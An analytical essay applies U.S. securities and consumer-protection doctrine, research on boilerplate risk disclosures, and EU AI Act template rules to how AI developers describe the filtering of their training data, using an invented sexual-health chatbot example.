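American securities law treats silence and half-truths differently. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) concerned a company that owned a business storing bulk liquids, including a fuel oil containing about 3% sulphur. In 2016 a UN agency adopted a 0.5% sulphur limit for ships' fuel, to take effect in 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil was declining, and its share price fell by about 41%.

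Moab, an investor, sued Macquarie, arguing that it had broken a regulation requiring companies to disclose known trends likely to affect their income. The Court unanimously held that breaking such a duty isn't enough for a private claim under Rule 10b-5(b), which covers falsehoods and half-truths told to investors but not pure omissions. To illustrate the difference, the Court compared a child who doesn't tell his parents that he ate a whole cake with one who tells them he had dessert. Its other example of a half-truth was a seller who mentions two possible new roads near a property but not a third that might run through it.

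By this standard, the technical reports in which Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of harm filtering weren't misleading. But readers can sometimes infer something from an omission. If a developer listed filters for violence, weapons and self-harm under the heading "Everything we filter", readers would conclude that it hadn't filtered pornography.

The Court expressly left open when a half-truth is misleading. An earlier case about opinions gives more guidance.

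### Opinions about a filter

Omnicare, a company that supplied medicines to nursing-home residents, said in a share-offering document that it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued as well. In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong.

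An opinion can still mislead, because readers may reasonably assume that it rests on some inquiry. If a company writes "we believe our conduct is lawful" without consulting a lawyer, or against its lawyers' advice, investors have good reason to complain. The Court didn't decide whether Omnicare had done anything like this and sent the case back to the lower courts.

A company doesn't have to mention every fact that counts against its opinion. In the Court's example, six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer doubts it. The company can leave out the doubt, even if the junior lawyer later proves right. Readers must also take account of hedges, the surrounding text and the customs of the industry. But they can expect more checking behind a specific claim than behind a general one. If a chief executive says she believes there are 1.3 million televisions in the warehouse, someone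 has presumably counted them. Saying she believes there are enough to meet demand suggests less checking.

A developer that writes "we believe our filter leaves useful medical writing intact" gives readers reason to think that someone looked at what the filter removed. If nobody did, the sentence is misleading even if the developer believes it.

### Praise and warnings

Puffery is praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on, and courts usually dismiss claims based on it. *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation*, a 2021 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, deals with both puffery and warnings. In 2018 Google found that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data to outside developers for three years. According to the complaint, senior executives were warned in a memo of the consequences of disclosing the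 problem and decided to conceal it. Investors in Google's parent company, Alphabet, sued, challenging a dozen statements.

The court dismissed the claims about ten of the statements. Several were assurances, such as that Google had a "very robust and strong privacy program", which the court classed as vague commitments, aspirations or puffery. It said investors know how to discount executives' optimism, so such statements mislead only if they contain a concrete description of the past or present. The investors had also complained that Google left its chair empty at a Senate hearing, but the court said an empty chair isn't a statement.

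Google's reference to its "commitment to advancing AI safely and responsibly" in the Gemini 3 Pro summary would probably count as puffery too. OpenAI's phrase "filtered for quality and safety" is more concrete because it reports an action, and it would be false if OpenAI had applied no safety filter. But "safety" is undefined, so the phrase commits OpenAI to little more than having applied some safety filter. The puffery defence therefore gives developers a reason to be vague. That does little harm if readers ignore vague praise, but under the defence this is assumed without being tested.

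The other two statements were in Alphabet's quarterly reports of April and July 2018. Alphabet assured investors there had been no material changes to the risks described in its last annual report, which had warned that privacy concerns "could" damage its reputation. The court held that such a warning can mislead investors if the company knows the risk has already materialised. Alphabet argued that Google had fixed the bug before the reports were filed, but the court answered that an exposure lasting three years still pointed to serious problems with Google's security controls.

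In *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023), the Ninth Circuit applied the same reasoning to the Cambridge Analytica scandal. About 250,000 Facebook users took a personality quiz that let an academic collect data on more than 30 million people, and he shared the data with Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. By the end of 2015, Facebook had told the firm that it was breaking Facebook's policies. In February 2017, Facebook warned investors that a failure to prevent improper access to user data "could result in the loss or misuse of such data".

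Two of the three judges held that investors would have understood this as a purely hypothetical risk, although it had already happened. The third, Patrick Bumatay, dissented, saying the investors hadn't adequately alleged that Facebook knew its business or reputation had already suffered. The majority replied that the misuse of data was enough to make the warning misleading, even if Facebook didn't yet know how much harm would follow.

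In both rulings, the judges decided only that the investors' allegations were strong enough for the cases to continue, not that the company had deceived anyone. The U.S. Supreme Court dismissed Facebook's appeal in a one-sentence order, *Facebook, Inc. v. Amalgamated Bank* (2024), without ruling on the issue. That leaves the Ninth Circuit's decision standing, as the law firm BCLP explains in *U.S. Supreme Court Changes Its Mind, Will Not Decide Facebook Dispute* (2024). The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), which sided with Facebook, still considers the decision wrong. In its view, risk warnings are about the future, and reasonable investors don't infer anything about the past from them.

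The objection holds for some warnings but not all. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondents*, which supports the investors, gives an example of each. Someone who says "I could lose my job if I'm ever arrested" misleads listeners if the police arrested them last week. But someone who says that next month's outdoor concert will be cancelled if it rains doesn't mislead anyone by failing to mention yesterday's rain, because nobody would infer that yesterday was dry.

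### How far this fits "may include"

Like the warnings from Alphabet and Facebook, OpenAI's statement that its measures "may include" four tools hedges about something the company presumably knew, but the hedge has the opposite effect. "Could" led investors to think that something hadn't happened when it had, whereas "may include" is more likely to make customers think that a developer used a tool when it possibly didn't, since people rarely list tools they never use. If OpenAI used all four, the phrase understates its work and does little harm. If a developer used only one, the phrase would be a half-truth, though of a different kind from Facebook's, because it would suggest work that the developer hadn't done.

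The Facebook reasoning fits better when customers are worried about the filter itself. A history archive could read that Google's process "may involve" filtering harmful content, such as violence, and hope that accounts of massacres were still in the data. If Google had removed them, it would be presenting something it knew had happened as a possibility, and the archive might rely on the wrong model. If Google hadn't filtered violent content at all, the same words could give a school too much confidence.

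The closest match would be a warning about errors, such as "our filters may remove some useful content". Every filter makes mistakes, so this warning is normally as harmless as the remark about the concert. It becomes more like the remark about being arrested if the developer knows that its filter has removed most of the writing on a subject.

### Green claims and software without bias

Consumer regulators have long dealt with vague product claims. In its Green Guides, the FTC advises companies not to call a product "eco-friendly" without qualification, because consumers read many different benefits into the word and hardly any company could prove them all. A company can solve this by stating the particular benefit clearly and prominently, but it should also consider whether providing that benefit causes harm elsewhere. By analogy, a developer that calls its model "safer because we removed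 pornography" should consider whether the model now gives worse advice about contraception.

The Green Guides also cover claims that a product is free of something. Such a claim can be true and still deceptive if the product contains a different substance that poses a similar risk. For example, a developer could truthfully claim that its data contains no pages from adult sites, yet mislead a school if it left in similar material from forums. The FTC lets a company call a product free of a substance found only at background levels if the company didn't add it intentionally and the trace doesn't cause the harm people associate with the substance. It makes sense to treat a filter's misses the same way, because a rule that allowed none would make every claim of removal deceptive. The Green Guides aren't binding law, but they apply to sales between businesses as well as sales to consumers.

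Since 27 September 2026, an amendment to the European Union's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices has banned generic environmental claims to consumers, such as "green" or "eco-friendly", unless the seller can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance. A claim isn't generic if the seller gives the specifics clearly and prominently in the same medium. For example, "climate-friendly packaging" is generic, but a claim that all the energy used to make the packaging came from renewable sources is specific. The amendment also bans claims about a whole product that are true of only part of it. A developer makes a similar mistake if it says that it filtered "our training data" when it filtered only the post-training data.

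A ban on the word "safety" would be harder to justify. Sellers making environmental claims can meet recognised standards, such as the EU's Ecolabel, but filtering has no such standards. The environmental ban also concerns sales claims, and most filtering statements appear in technical documents. But the requirement to explain a claim in the same medium would suit filtering statements well. A customer who reads "filtered for safety" in a model card shouldn't have to search a research blog to find out what the developer means.

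The FTC's case against IntelliVision is the closest to one about filtering. The company exaggerated the number of faces in its training data and advertised its facial recognition software as having "zero gender or racial bias". The FTC alleged that it had no support for the bias claim, and the software's error rates differed substantially by sex and race.

People disagree about what makes software biased, just as they disagree about what makes a page harmful. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) supported the complaint but refused to treat unequal error rates as the only definition of bias. Others might define it by the developers' intentions or by how carefully they tried to avoid disparities. He argued that if IntelliVision had a particular definition in mind, it should have stated it. Because it didn't, it needed to have evidence for every reasonable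 interpretation when it made the claim. One reasonable interpretation was equal error rates, which IntelliVision couldn't support.

The same argument applies to "harmful". A developer may choose its own definition, but if it doesn't disclose that definition, it should be able to support each reasonable reading of the word. This argument calls for some caution because Ferguson was explaining one commissioner's vote in a case that settled, so no court has tested his argument against IntelliVision. "Zero bias" is also an absolute claim, which is far easier to disprove than "filtered for safety". The settlement bars IntelliVision from making claims about accuracy or lack of bias unless competent testing supports them, according to *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*, a note by the law firm Faegre Drinker. A developer could reasonably apply that rule to its own claims about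 what a filter leaves intact.

### A test for filtering statements

These rules suggest that a filtering statement is misleading if a reasonable member of its audience would draw a conclusion about the filter from it, and a specific fact material to that audience contradicts that conclusion. The fact must also be one that the developer knew or would have learned from the checks the statement implies.

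Whether a vague filtering statement misleads depends on the whole document. A definition on the same page can clarify a vague phrase, but one published elsewhere usually can't. If reasonable readers would understand the phrase in different ways, the developer is responsible for each of those readings, as in Ferguson's argument.

The contradicting fact has to be specific. In *Omnicare*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that investors must identify particular facts about what the company investigated or knew, and that it isn't enough to allege that the company failed to reveal the basis for its opinion. This is hard for a developer's customers, who can't see the removed pages. The test is therefore most useful to developers, who can apply it before they publish.

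Whether the fact is material depends on the audience. The clinic pages matter to the company building the sexual-health chatbot but not to a bank.

The law is divided on whether a speaker must know that a statement is misleading. The pension funds in *Omnicare* sued under a statute that doesn't require intent to deceive, while the investors who sued Alphabet and Facebook had to show that the company acted knowingly or with extreme recklessness. The test falls between strict liability and a requirement of actual knowledge. Strict liability would be harsh for a technology this difficult to measure, because a developer can't disclose an error that nobody has found. But requiring actual knowledge would reward a developer for not checking for errors, even when its own statement suggests that it had checked.

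### Five sentences

The sentences and facts in this table are invented. The reader is the company building the sexual-health chatbot, except in the hash-matching example, where the reader is a school that wants to avoid a model trained on illegal images.

| Sentence | Fact left out | Misleading? |
|---|---|---|
| "We filter for safety." | The filter removed most clinic pages about sexual health | No, but it says very little |
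| "Our measures may include hash-matching, keyword rules and classifiers." | The developer used only keyword rules | Yes, if it trained the model on images |
| "We believe our filter leaves useful medical writing intact." | Nobody examined what the filter removed | Yes |
| "Our filter may remove some useful content." | The developer found that it had removed 80% of clinic pages | Yes |
| "We checked 5,000 pages removed by our pornography filter, and 98% were pornographic." | Nearly all the rest were clinic pages, and the filter removed most such pages in the data | Yes |

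The statement "We filter for safety" doesn't mislead the company, because the company couldn't reasonably conclude from it that the clinic pages were still in the training data. Some people would call removing frank writing about sex a safety measure. The same statement would mislead primary schools if the developer sold them the model after filtering out only information about weapons, because a school could reasonably take "safety" to cover pornography.

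The sentence about hash-matching is harder to judge. A careful reader would see from "may" that the developer hasn't promised to use every tool. But the developer has finished training the model and knows what it used, so readers would most naturally assume it listed three tools because it used all three at least sometimes. The school would probably conclude that the developer had checked for known illegal images. If the model was trained only on text, the same omission would hardly matter, because hash-matching is mainly useful for images and video.

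The opinion about medical writing is misleading for the reason given in *Omnicare*. The opinion would be acceptable if the developer had checked a reasonable sample and found few clinic pages, even if one of its seven reviewers disagreed about some of them. If the developer hasn't checked, it can write "we have not measured how much medical writing our filter removes", which is less reassuring but gives the company a reason to test the model.

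The warning about useful content would be fair if the developer had found only scattered mistakes. Once the developer knows about the 80%, "may" and "some" are both misleading. The company would plan for the ordinary errors of any filter, when it needs to replace most of the writing on its subject.

The most precise sentence may be the most misleading. Suppose the filter removed a million pages, and 2% of them, or 20,000, were not pornographic. If nearly all of those were clinic pages, and the original data contained only 25,000 clinic pages, the filter removed almost 80% of them. The 98% figure is accurate for the removed pages, but the company needs to know what share of clinic pages survived. The figure's precision also makes readers more confident that the developer looked closely. The reviewers would have found about 100 mistakes in their sample, nearly all on one subject, so the developer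 could hardly have missed the pattern. It could correct the sentence by adding that most of the mistakes were sexual-health pages and giving the share of such pages that the filter removed.

### Defences

The sophistication of a developer's customers is a good defence of vague statements, but a weaker one of half-truths. Many customers are software companies whose engineers know that "filtered for safety" is a loose phrase, and in *Omnicare* the U.S. Supreme Court expected readers to understand hedges and industry customs. But an expert can recognise that a figure of 98% leaves something out and still be unable to work out what it is, because customers don't have access to the pages that the developer deleted. The Court also considered an opinion especially likely to mislead when the speaker has special knowledge that the listener lacks, and cited an English judge who made the same point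 in 1884.

Everyone knows filters are imperfect, which is why a general warning about errors is usually harmless. But that knowledge is also a poor defence, because it doesn't tell a customer that a particular filter removed most of the writing on a particular subject. Facebook used a similar defence when it argued that newspapers had already reported Cambridge Analytica's conduct. The Ninth Circuit rejected it because Facebook had told the press only that it was investigating, and a month after the warning the company still said publicly that it had found no misconduct. Public information defeats a claim only if it reaches people clearly and credibly enough to correct the false impression. A developer that named C4's word list could fairly point to Dodge and colleagues' published audit of it, though a small charity might still need a link. If the developer mentioned only "keyword rules",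 its customers wouldn't know which audit to read.

The strongest defence is that developers have no general duty to describe their filters. *Macquarie* supports this defence if a developer says nothing, at least under the rule at issue in that case. But the defence fails once a developer makes a statement that would mislead without a further fact. Even then, the duty to complete the statement covers only its subject. A developer that describes its pornography filter may have to mention the clinic pages, but not how it removes duplicates.

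Developers might well respond by saying less. Omnicare made this argument about opinions, but the Court was unconvinced, partly because sellers who want to promote their products have to say something about them. That incentive is probably weaker for filters, since few customers choose a model for its filtering. Under the test, DeepSeek's shortened V4 model card is less likely to mislead than its 2025 list of harmful categories because it makes fewer specific claims that readers could rely on, but readers also learn less from it.

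## What research on boilerplate disclosure shows

A filtering statement such as "We filter for safety" can be almost useless even if it misleads nobody, because it would fit nearly every model on the market. It is boilerplate, standard wording that suits many firms or products equally well and so reveals little about any one of them. Most research on boilerplate concerns 10-Ks, the annual reports that American public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Since late 2005 these reports have had to include a section on the main risks to the business, and the SEC has told companies to leave out warnings that any firm could give.

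*The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) cites a warning from Eagle Materials, which makes building materials, that economic conditions might affect the value of its pension assets. An SEC official called this "too broad and generic" and couldn't see why the risk would be unique to the company. A customer could make the same complaint about a statement that training data was "filtered for quality and safety".

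### Measuring boilerplate

In *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017) measured boilerplate by listing every four-word phrase that at least 75% of companies used in the same year, then counting the words in any sentence containing one. By this measure, the median annual report was 29% boilerplate. They also counted "sticky" sentences, which share an eight-word phrase with the same company's previous report. These made up 67%.

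Other measures compare whole documents. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) uses four of them, including cosine similarity, which runs from 0 for texts with no words in common to 1 for texts that use the same words in the same proportions. When neither sentence repeats a word, the cosine similarity of two sentences is the number of words they share divided by the square root of the product of their lengths in words. The paper compares "We expect demand to increase" with "We expect worldwide demand to increase". These have five and six words and share five, so their similarity is 5/√30, or 0.91. "We expect weakness in sales" shares only two words with the first sentence, so their similarity is 2/√25, or 0.40.

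These measures count words and ignore meaning. "We removed medical pages" and "We never removed medical pages" have a similarity of 0.89, although the difference would matter a great deal to a sexual-health charity.

Hope and colleagues measured the opposite of boilerplate, which they call specificity. Their software counts the names of people, places and organisations, along with percentages, sums of money, dates and times, and divides the total by the number of words. The average risk section had about five such items per 100 words. To check the measure, they asked accounting students to rate 95 risk sections by hand. The students' ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with the software's, so the software captures only part of what people mean by "specific".

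Counting specific items would probably work less well on filtering statements. "On 3 March 2026 our team in Dublin filtered the data for safety" contains two specific items in 13 words, about three times the average rate, but gives a customer almost no useful information. "We kept pages that give medical advice about sex" contains none, yet it includes the information the charity needs.

### How a disclosure rule produced more boilerplate

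Dyer and colleagues studied 75,991 annual reports that 10,452 companies filed between 1996 and 2013. The median length rose from about 23,000 words to almost 50,000 while the amount of boilerplate tripled, so the boilerplate share must have risen by something like 40%. The reports also became less specific almost every year.

They then used software that sorts text into topics by finding words that tend to occur together. Three of the 150 topics accounted for virtually all the growth: the fair value of assets, internal financial controls and risk factors. New rules had required companies to write more about all three.

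The rule on risk factors had its largest effect on the companies with the least to report. Companies with very volatile share prices had mostly described their risks before the rule required it in 2005. Companies with stable share prices added a lot of text after the rule, and their text was more generic and repetitive, with fewer numbers. After the rule on fair value, by contrast, companies with many intangible assets, such as patents and brands, expanded the fair value part of their reports by more than twice as much as companies with few, and neither group's text was consistently more generic. Dyer and colleagues think companies had more freedom under this rule to tailor what they wrote to what was material.

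This evidence is descriptive. Dyer and colleagues didn't test whether the longer reports were less informative, and they accept that standard wording might help some readers by making unusual statements stand out. Miller (2017), in *Discussion of “the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure”*, advises caution about drawing strong conclusions from any one finding because the study is so high-level.

Later evidence points the same way, though. Allen Matkins' *Boilerplate Risk Factors*, a law firm's blog post, quotes a study by Stephen Choi, Mitu Gulati, Xuan Liu and Adam Pritchard of what 3,000 companies wrote about Covid-19 between 2020 and 2023. The pandemic affected airlines and software firms very differently, so companies had good reason to write their own disclosures, but the study found "follow the leader" copying of the earliest ones. The SEC changed its rules in 2020, but risk sections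 kept growing until they levelled off in 2023, according to *Risk Factor Length Still Not Decreasing but Holding Stable* (2023), a post about a review of 440 large companies.

### Whether specific wording helps readers

Hope and colleagues tested whether investors respond more when risk sections are more specific, using 14,865 annual reports from 2006 to 2011. They measured how far each company's share price moved, in either direction, in the three days around the filing, after adjusting for market movements. The average movement was 4%. An increase of one standard deviation in specificity was associated with an extra 0.08 percentage points of movement, a fiftieth of the average, and about 2% more trading volume.

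The effect is small but probably real. Companies that write specifically might already have shares that move more, so Hope and colleagues compared each company's 2006 specificity score with its share price from 2001 to 2004, before the rule existed. The scores didn't predict share price movements in those years. Hope and colleagues also found that most of the effect came from numbers, especially sums of money and dates, while the effect of names wasn't statistically significant.

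A larger price movement shows that investors used the information, but not that they made better decisions. A second test comes closer to measuring whether specific disclosures help readers judge risk. Analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley publish an optimistic and a pessimistic valuation of each company alongside their main one. If they judge risk well, their main valuation should be less accurate for companies where the gap between the other two is wide. In a sample of 627 cases, this was true of companies whose risk sections were in the most specific fifth, but there was no reliable link for companies in the least specific fifth. The sample is small and comes from one bank, but generic text seems to have made risk harder to judge even for professional analysts.

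Filzen, McBrayer and Shannon (2023), in *Risk Factor Disclosures*, found that investors and analysts reacted too little to new risk warnings in quarterly reports, mainly when a warning was important but not specific about how the risk would affect the business.

*The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (2014) found that companies facing greater risk disclose more risk factors, that they write most about the kinds of risk they face, and that share prices reflect the information. A reader can learn something from how much a company writes on a subject, even if the sentences are dull. Filtering statements offer much less of this evidence because most are only a sentence or two long.

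### Changes that nobody noticed

Baxter International, a medical company, filed its report for 2009 on 23 February 2010. The report mentioned the US medical device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), 71% more often than the previous year's report had, and the company's Colleague infusion pump nearly three times as often. Baxter had also changed a warning about possible "additional charges" for the pump to "substantial additional charges". The share price barely moved for two months. Then the New York Times reported that the FDA was tightening its rules on such pumps and, ten days later, that Baxter was recalling its own. The shares lost more than 20% in about two weeks.

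Cohen and colleagues found the same pattern across American public companies from 1995 to 2014. They sorted companies into fifths by how similar each report was to the previous year's, and calculated the return from buying shares in the companies whose reports had changed least and betting against those whose reports had changed most. This strategy earned between 0.34 and 0.58 percentage points a month more than standard models of risk predict. When they looked only at changes to the risk section, it earned up to 1.88 points a month. By a count of positive and negative words, 86% of the changes were negative in tone.

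The share prices didn't react when companies filed the reports, only when the news came out later by other routes. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to inattention, and two further results support this explanation. The delayed effect was weaker for reports where the SEC's download records showed that many investors had also fetched the previous year's version, presumably to compare the two. It was also weaker when the company itself drew the comparison, with a phrase such as "compared to last year". Companies print last year's figures next to this year's in their accounts, but they don't do this for the text, and even investors with a great deal of money at stake evidently didn't compare the texts themselves.

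Such readers miss edits like Google's change from "involves" to "may involve" filtering harmful content. To notice that change, a reader had to find an older model card and compare the sentences.

### Why companies keep writing it

Even if specific wording helps investors, companies have a reason to avoid it, because it can also help competitors. Hope and colleagues found that companies with high research spending, which have more secrets to protect, wrote less specifically.

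American law protects a company whose forecast turns out wrong if it gave investors meaningful warnings alongside the forecast. Congress intended to exclude boilerplate. Huang, Shen and Zang (2018), in *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005*, point out that the mandatory risk section may provide this protection. Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2021), in *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, found that judges were less likely to find warnings inadequate when they were longer and more generic.

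The 2018 working version uses data from 144 lawsuits in which a judge ruled on the warnings, covering 231 annual reports. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile for vagueness made a ruling of "inadequate" 13.7% less likely, and the same move for length made it 7.6% less likely. The judges' reasoning helps explain these results, since they most often rejected a company's warnings for leaving out an important risk, and a broad warning covers more possibilities than a narrow one. One judge supported a ruling for Motorola partly by noting that its warnings ran to more than eight pages. Another approved wording because it was "virtually identical" to what a higher court had accepted.

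The SEC's reviewers also seem to reward conformity, but only slightly. They were less likely to query risk sections that resembled others in the same industry, by about 0.5% for the same move between percentiles. The 2021 paper also reports that competitors borrow a company's wording more often once a judge approves it.

Cazier and colleagues don't show that vagueness causes these results. Companies with generic warnings might be better advised in other ways, and the lawsuit sample includes only companies that investors had sued. The protection also covers forecasts, whereas a filtering statement describes what the developer has already done. But the incentive to be vague is much the same for both, because vague sentences are hard to prove wrong.

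### How readers treat silence and vague words

Economists have long argued that readers can protect themselves by assuming the worst about whatever a seller leaves out. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a game in which a sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5 and either reveals it truthfully or stays silent. A receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more for a more accurate guess, and the sender earns more for a higher one.

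In theory, almost nobody should stay silent. Suppose receivers treat silence as a 3, the average. Senders with a 4 or 5 would then reveal their numbers, so silence would mean a 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2. Senders with a 3 would then reveal theirs too, which would lower the average to 1.5, so senders with a 2 would do the same. In the end, only senders with a 1 would have reason to stay silent, and receivers would know that silence means a 1.

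The players didn't behave like this. Senders revealed good numbers and hid bad ones, and many receivers guessed too high when a sender stayed silent. Senders predicted these high guesses fairly accurately, and those who expected them most strongly hid more. Receivers made this mistake when they didn't get repeated feedback on their guesses. A company that licenses a model is in a similar position, since it may never find out what a filter removed.

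The game exaggerates how suspicious a customer should be, because receivers knew that the sender had seen the number and could reveal it for free. A developer that is silent about medical pages may be hiding a bad result, but it may also never have counted them, or its lawyers may object to publishing anything.

In another laboratory experiment, Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021), in *Spin Doctors*, found that senders profited by using vague wording to fool receivers who didn't think about why a message was vague. When a rule required any disclosure to be precise, more senders stayed silent, which also fooled these naive receivers. Even so, the rule left those receivers better off overall. This is the best available evidence on the worry that stricter standards would make developers say less. It suggests that they might well do so, but that naive readers could still gain.

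In *A Theory of Vagueness and Privacy Risk Perception*, Jaspreet Bhatia, Travis Breaux and colleagues (2016) listed vague terms from 15 privacy policies, including "may", "generally" and "as needed". In surveys based on invented scenarios, people became less willing to share their personal information as the wording became vaguer, possibly because the hedged words described a harm. "May include hash-matching" describes a safeguard, so hedges about filters might still reassure people.

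### Whether anyone reads disclosures

All this matters only if people open the document. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. Annual reports also get few readers, considering what is at stake. Cohen and colleagues cite a finding that investors download the average 10-K from the SEC's website only about 28 times immediately after it is filed, though they can also get it elsewhere.

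In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider use evidence of this kind to argue against mandatory disclosure in general. For disclosure to work, lawmakers must choose the right facts, companies must present them intelligibly, and people must notice, understand and use them. Disclosure fails if any of these steps fails, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider think such failures are normal. They argue that shorter and plainer forms don't solve the problem, because each form still competes for attention with all the others a person receives. They think lawmakers keep choosing disclosure because it looks like action and costs the government very little.

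The usual reply is that most people don't need to read a disclosure if someone else reads it for them. Analysts read annual reports for investors, journalists read them for the public, and consumer groups compare contracts. This reply is strong for AI models because companies that build on a model can read its documentation for their users, and the AI Accountability Lab already grades the public summaries.

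But intermediaries can pass on only what a disclosure contains. Morgan Stanley's analysts had the time and training to study risk sections, yet their assessments were reliable only for companies that wrote specifically. The reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider therefore holds only if the disclosure is specific enough to be useful.

### From annual reports to model documentation

Research on 10-Ks draws on thousands of companies, whereas the AI Accountability Lab lists only 80 published summaries, too few to detect an effect as small as the one Hope and colleagues found. But one person can read all 80 and notice without software that OpenAI and SpacexAI use the same sentence. A small field may also be more prone to copying, since two or three large developers can set the wording for everyone else.

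The lack of a share price is a more serious difference. An investor who never reads annual reports still gets some protection from those who do, because their trading moves the price that everyone pays. The price of using a model doesn't fall when one careful customer discovers that a filter removed most writing on contraception. Unless that customer publishes the discovery, other customers have to find it out for themselves. Researchers also lose their main way of telling whether a disclosure mattered to anyone, and would have to look for other signs, such as whether customers who read it test the model differently.

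Expert buyers are less of a safeguard than they seem, although they are probably better than the laboratory players at asking why a sentence is vague. Professional investors missed the changes to Baxter's report, and a fund manager had more money at stake in the wording of that report than an engineer choosing between models has in the wording of a model card.

The evidence for specific wording is weakest for companies like AI developers. When Hope and colleagues split their sample, specificity had a measurable effect only among companies that reported no research spending, and every large AI developer spends heavily on research. This may be because research-intensive companies keep their most useful details secret, so the details they do disclose matter less. If so, a developer could publish many dates, percentages and names without telling customers anything they need to know.

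The 2005 rule on risk disclosure is a closer parallel. Companies with little risk to report filled the space with generic text, and the EU's form seems to have had a similar effect on developers that had previously published nothing about filtering. But the rule on fair value produced more tailored text, so mandates don't always lead to boilerplate.

No published experiment appears to have tested how readers understand a filtering statement. The laboratory games used numbers, the privacy surveys concerned people's own data, and the research on annual reports measured what investors did with their money. Researchers could test this cheaply by showing people who choose models for companies one of several versions of the same statement, such as "filtered for safety", "may include keyword rules" and a full definition with exceptions, and asking them what they think is missing from the training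 data. Until someone does, it remains a guess whether hedged wording makes such readers too confident in a filter or too suspicious of it.

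## What existing laws and standards require

No law in the European Union or California expressly requires a developer to tell the public how it defines harmful content when filtering training data. A company that wants to know how filtering affected lawful pages about sexual health must rely on less obvious provisions, some of which give it more information than developers' public summaries do.

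### The EU's public summary

Section 3.2 of the EU's form, "Removal of illegal content", has a single box for a "general description of measures taken". The European Commission gives blacklists, keywords and classifiers as examples, and says that developers needn't reveal specific details of their internal practices. It calls such measures "advisable" if the data is likely to include illegal content, particularly child sexual abuse material, terrorist content or unauthorised copies of protected works. Developers must therefore describe any measures they take, but the form itself doesn't require them to take any.

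Section 3.2 does not cover lawful pornography. Its measures also exclude "data selection practices", such as choosing data to make a model more capable. That example suggests that the Commission was thinking of quality filters, but a developer who needed a further argument could say that removing pornography is also a form of selection.

Readers also cannot work out how much a filter removed, because developers report the size of their data only after pre-processing and choose from just three ranges. For text, the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so a developer could delete nine-tenths of its corpus and still report the same range.

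An instruction in another part of the form could lead developers to disclose more. They must list every large public dataset they used (one that exceeds 3% of their public data of that type), and Common Crawl snapshots count as public datasets. If they trained on only part of a dataset, they must indicate their "general approach" to selecting that part. A developer that removed adult sites from Common Crawl used only part of it, so on a natural reading it should mention the blocklist. But a single sentence would probably be enough, and the instruction doesn't cover pages that the developer's own crawler collected.

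The Commission's AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly and demand changes. Developers that don't comply risk a fine of up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That gives the form far more force than a model card, but the AI Office can't use it to get information that the form doesn't require.

### The draft that covered "unwanted" content

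An earlier version of the form did cover lawful material. In January 2025, the European AI Office presented an outline to one of the groups working on the EU's code of practice. The slides, *Template for summary of training data* (2025), include a section called "Removal of unwanted content". Developers would have had to describe the content they deemed unwanted and list the measures they took to avoid or remove it. By July, the section covered "illegal" rather than "unwanted" content and required a general description of the measures instead of a list.

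Suppose a developer removed all sexually explicit text. Under the outline, it would have had to say that it considered such text unwanted, which would have warned the company building the sexual-health chatbot to ask about medical pages. Under the final form, the developer can write that it uses classifiers against illegal content, without mentioning sexually explicit text. The same goes for lawful writing about weapons, violence, extremism or AI. Most value choices in filtering concern lawful text, so the final form no longer requires developers to disclose most of them.

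Open Future's *Our feedback on the first outline for the AI training data template* (2025), written with the Mozilla Foundation, had criticised the outline for a different reason. It argued that letting developers define "unwanted" for themselves gave them too much discretion, so copyright holders, researchers and consumer groups couldn't be certain that developers respected their rights. That is a fair objection to a rule meant to protect legal rights, but the developer's own definition is useful to a company choosing a model, because the company wants to know what that developer counted as unwanted. Open Future had also asked for more detail about filtering, partly to help consumer groups judge how developers try to prevent discriminatory outputs. The final form removed the developers' discretion by not covering lawful content.

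The Commission's notice gives no specific reason for the change, but two seem likely. In the AI Office's consultation, companies had opposed disclosing how they treat their data. The AI Act also says the summary should help people exercise their rights under EU law, and nobody has a right to have a lawful web page included in a training set. The second reason isn't entirely convincing, because the Commission counts consumer protection and non-discrimination among the relevant rights. A word list that deletes far more writing in one dialect than in another is relevant to non-discrimination even if every deleted page was lawful.

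### Documents for regulators and business customers

The AI Act also requires developers to prepare two sets of documents that they don't have to publish, one for regulators and one for downstream providers. The Act defines downstream providers as firms that build a general-purpose model into their own AI systems. The information for regulators, listed in Annex XI, includes how the developer obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered its data, and how it looked for unsuitable sources and identifiable biases. The list for downstream providers, in Annex XII, is shorter but still includes the developer's "curation methodologies".

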